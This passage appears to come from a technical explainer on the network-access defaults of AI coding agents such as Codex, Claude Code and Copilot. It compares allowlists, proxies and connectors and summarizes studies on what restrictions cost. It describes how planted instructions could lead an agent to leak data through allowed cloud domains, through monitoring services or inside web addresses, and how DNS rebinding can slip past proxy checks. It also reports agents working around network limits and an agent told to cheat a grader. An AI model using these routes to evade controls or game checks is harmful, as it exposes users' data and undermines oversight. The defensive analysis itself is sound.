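Anthropic and GitHub also control where their cloud coding agents can connect, but both allow access to some sites by default. Agents that run on the user's own computer have different defaults. The table gives the defaults in 2026. For Codex cloud, it uses the original settings because the default in the rebuilt version is unclear.

| Agent | Default network access | What the user can change |
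|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Off while the agent works | Turn it on, choose domains, limit HTTP methods |
| Claude Code in the cloud | On, for a ready-made list of sites | Turn it off, edit the list, or open it fully |
| Codex CLI | Off for commands; web search uses stored pages | Turn it on, with or without domain rules |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | No sandbox; permission rules apply | Turn on a sandbox whose domain list starts empty |

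### Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in the cloud

When Claude Code runs in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, it has one of three levels of network access: None, Limited or Full. A new environment starts at Limited with "Allow package managers" ticked, so the agent can contact package registries, code hosts and many other developer sites. This default is similar to Common dependencies in Codex cloud, except that Codex users have to turn on internet access first.

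Codex cloud gives setup scripts open network access, but Anthropic's Claude Code applies its network level to them too, so a malicious package that runs code during installation can contact only the permitted sites. Installs therefore fail when the level is None, and users can't simply download dependencies and then keep the agent offline, as they can in Codex cloud. The nearest equivalent is to start a session at Limited and then switch the environment to None, which affects running sessions within about a minute.

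Anthropic's default list would also have blocked the Azure server that Rehberger used against Codex. An entry covers subdomains only if it begins with an asterisk, and the entry `azure.com` doesn't. But the list includes `*.amazonaws.com`, so an attacker could probably use a server rented from Amazon for the same attack. The list also includes Google's cloud storage and the monitoring services Datadog and Honeycomb, where an agent could upload data with an attacker's key. A limit on HTTP methods would make such uploads harder, but Anthropic's network settings don't include one.

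Claude Code's None setting blocks less than Codex cloud's Off setting. A session set to None can still use GitHub, contact any site for which the user has stored a network secret, and use MCP connectors. MCP is a standard for linking agents to outside services, such as a company's chat or document system. Connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so the session's domain list doesn't apply to it. A connector could bring in hostile text or carry private data out, and Anthropic advises users to turn off any they don't need.

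Storing a network secret in Claude Code can widen the agent's access, because the sites listed for that secret become reachable even if the network level would otherwise block them. As in the rebuilt Codex Cloud, a proxy supplies the credential and the agent never sees it. Anthropic never attaches these secrets to requests to the main package registries, so an agent can't use one to publish a package on npm in the user's name.

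GitHub traffic has tighter rules. A separate proxy holds the user's real GitHub credentials and blocks API requests about any repository that the user hasn't attached to the session. If the agent follows planted instructions to copy private code into an unrelated public repository through the API, the request fails. Codex cloud's github.com entry doesn't distinguish between repositories. The proxy's protection is weaker when a session has both a private and a public repository attached, because the agent can read a stranger's issue in the public one and post a comment there.

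Companies have less central control over domains in Claude Code than in the rebuilt Codex Cloud, which has workspace-wide network restrictions. A Claude Code administrator can create a shared environment with a standard domain list, but can't apply it to employees' personal environments.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent also had limited internet access by default. As GitHub described it in 2025, a firewall let the agent reach GitHub's own services and a recommended list of sites for downloading dependencies, a looser default than Codex cloud's. When the firewall blocked a request, GitHub added a warning to the pull request with the address and the command involved, so reviewers didn't have to search a work log for signs of an attack. The firewall covered only commands that the agent ran through its shell tool, not setup steps or MCP servers, and GitHub cautioned that sophisticated attacks might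 get past it.

### Agents on the user's computer

An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read much more than one repository, but the developer is often there to approve or refuse a risky step. Codex CLI uses both a sandbox and approvals. Commands have no network access by default, and Codex asks the user before running one that needs it. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes how Codex enforces file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

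A user can turn on network access for all commands, but this doesn't limit which domains the commands can reach. OpenAI provides a separate local proxy for that, which is off by default. Once running, the proxy blocks every outside site unless the user adds a rule allowing it. If the user turns on network access but forgets the proxy, commands can contact any site directly. Codex cloud makes this mistake less likely because its On switch brings up the domain settings.

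The rules are more precise than OpenAI's cloud list appears to be. An entry for `example.com` matches only that name, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains, and `**.example.com` matches both. An entry for `azure.com` would therefore not have let Codex reach Rehberger's rented server. The user can also deny a domain, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. *Permissions*, an OpenAI guide from July 2026, explains how to save such rules in named profiles, alongside rules about which files commands may read or change.

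To protect the user's private network, the proxy also blocks local and private addresses by default, even when an allowed domain name resolves to one. An attacker may try to get around this by changing a domain's address after the proxy has checked it, which is known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its checks reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, and recommends further controls at a lower level of the network for users who face such attackers.

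OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* has a "limited" mode for read-only access that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Like Codex cloud's restricted setting, this mode can't stop an agent from putting stolen data in a web address.

OpenAI applies tighter rules to its own staff than it offers in Common dependencies. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a sample of the configuration, which automatically allows Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's subdomains and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Codex needs approval to contact an unfamiliar domain, but a second AI agent reviews some requests and approves those it classifies as low-risk. This interrupts the user less often, but the second agent can make mistakes too.

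An approval step suits a local agent better than one working unattended in the cloud. If a cloud agent needs an unlisted domain while its user is asleep, it has to wait or continue without that site. A user at the keyboard can decide immediately, but may start approving requests without reading them if there are many.

Claude Code has a similar local sandbox, which is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, once the user turns the sandbox on, commands can connect only through a proxy, and the list of allowed domains starts empty. The list doesn't limit Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules, so an agent whose user allows only one package registry could still read pages elsewhere. By default, sandboxed commands can also read most files on the machine, including stored login keys, so the domain list helps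 protect those files as well as the project's code.

### Stored search results and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Codex CLI's web search has its own setting and works even when commands have no network access. By default, the search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI considers this safer because it reduces the agent's exposure to arbitrary live content.

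The index makes an attack harder. An attacker can't have the agent read a new malicious page immediately, because the page must enter the index first. The attacker's server also can't send a harmless page to OpenAI's indexing program and then a different one to the agent. The search tool can't leak data in a web address either, because a lookup in OpenAI's index doesn't contact the site's server.

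The protection doesn't cover hostile pages already in the index. The agent can still follow instructions in them, such as adding a backdoor to the user's code. OpenAI tells users to treat stored results as untrusted. The search setting also doesn't control other connections. If the user has given commands open network access, text from a stored page can lead the agent to send data out with `curl`. Users can choose live search, and Codex switches to it by default when they give the agent full access to the machine.

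OpenAI uses the same idea in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it introduced for organizations in February 2026 and extended to all logged-in users in June. The mode limits browsing to stored content, so an injected instruction has fewer ways to send private data to an outside site. Willison thinks the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings offer weaker protection. OpenAI had a practical reason not to make it the default, since many people use ChatGPT to look up current information. Users who turn it on should still check the network settings of each Codex environment, because those settings determine which sites that environment's commands can contact.

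### What restrictions cost in completed work

Tighter limits can stop an agent from finishing its task. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 12 combinations of a language model and a coding program, including three OpenAI models running in Codex. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They ran each combination three times under each policy on all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system administration problems.

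The baseline policy gave the agent an open network and root access (full administrator rights). The middle policy removed only root access. The strictest policy further limited the agent's privileges, made most system files read-only, and sent all traffic through a proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains. Davidovich and colleagues adapted the allowlist from Claude Code's default and deliberately didn't add sites to suit the tasks. They didn't tell the agents about the restrictions.

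Under the strictest policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex lost 18 points, and its costs rose by 16%.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. The table shows the average results for the other 82.

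| Result | Open access | No root access | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three-quarters of the fall in success came from removing root access, before the researchers restricted the network. The remaining 1.8 points came from the domain list and the other added restrictions together. This suggests that a broad list reduces an agent's success fairly little on average, although the results don't separate its effect from that of the other restrictions.

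Agents could often find another source when the list blocked the usual one. The benchmark's own solutions to 36 tasks each needed at least one outside site. Together they used 30 sites, and the list allowed only nine of them. Yet the list alone made only one task impossible. For example, an agent that couldn't reach the usual site for R packages could get them from a site on the list.

These detours take time and money. Davidovich and colleagues found that restrictions roughly tripled the median cost of two tasks. Across 200 restricted runs, they attributed the extra cost almost entirely to agents building workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Agents also kept trying blocked sites, and those that met the network barrier averaged 10.5 blocked requests per run.

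A Codex cloud user can avoid some of this drawback by installing tools during setup, while the network is open, whereas the agents in the study had to install what they needed under the restrictions. The researchers compared a long list with an open network but didn't test a complete block, so the results don't show what a user gives up by leaving access off. The researchers also didn't test whether the restrictions would stop an attacker.

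### Why an allowed domain opens a whole service

A task usually needs one particular action on a site, such as downloading a package, but a domain list controls only which site the agent can contact. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) from the University of Padua and UC San Diego describe encountering this problem while building SplitBench. The system is designed to grade coding agents without letting them cheat, so it runs an agent's code in one environment and keeps the expected answers in another. The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to SplitBench.

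SplitBench lets an agent contact only the domains that its task allows. Its proxy also checks that an allowed name doesn't lead to an internal address or conceal a connection to a different site. But the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of the connection, so it can't distinguish an intended use of an allowed service from a harmful one. An agent allowed to download software from a site might also find a published answer there, or store data for a later run to collect.

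The researchers told an AI agent to obtain passing grades without solving the tasks. Even when the agent could read the grading code, SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts. Most of the other 42 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. These figures measure cheating on grades, not how well the domain list prevents data theft. The researchers had told the agent not to attack the proxy or post data to outside services.

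The gap matters even without a hostile web page. Houlamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 sandbox escape, in which models worked around network limits without an outside attacker.

The researchers suggest rules that govern individual requests as well as domains. Such a rule might let an agent download from a package registry but not publish there. To enforce it, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and interpret requests according to how each service works. Codex cloud's limit on HTTP methods is a simple rule of this kind, and Claude Code's GitHub proxy goes further by checking which repository an API request concerns. Detailed rules for every service would take much more work to maintain than a list of domain names, and a rule could become wrong if a service changed its interface.
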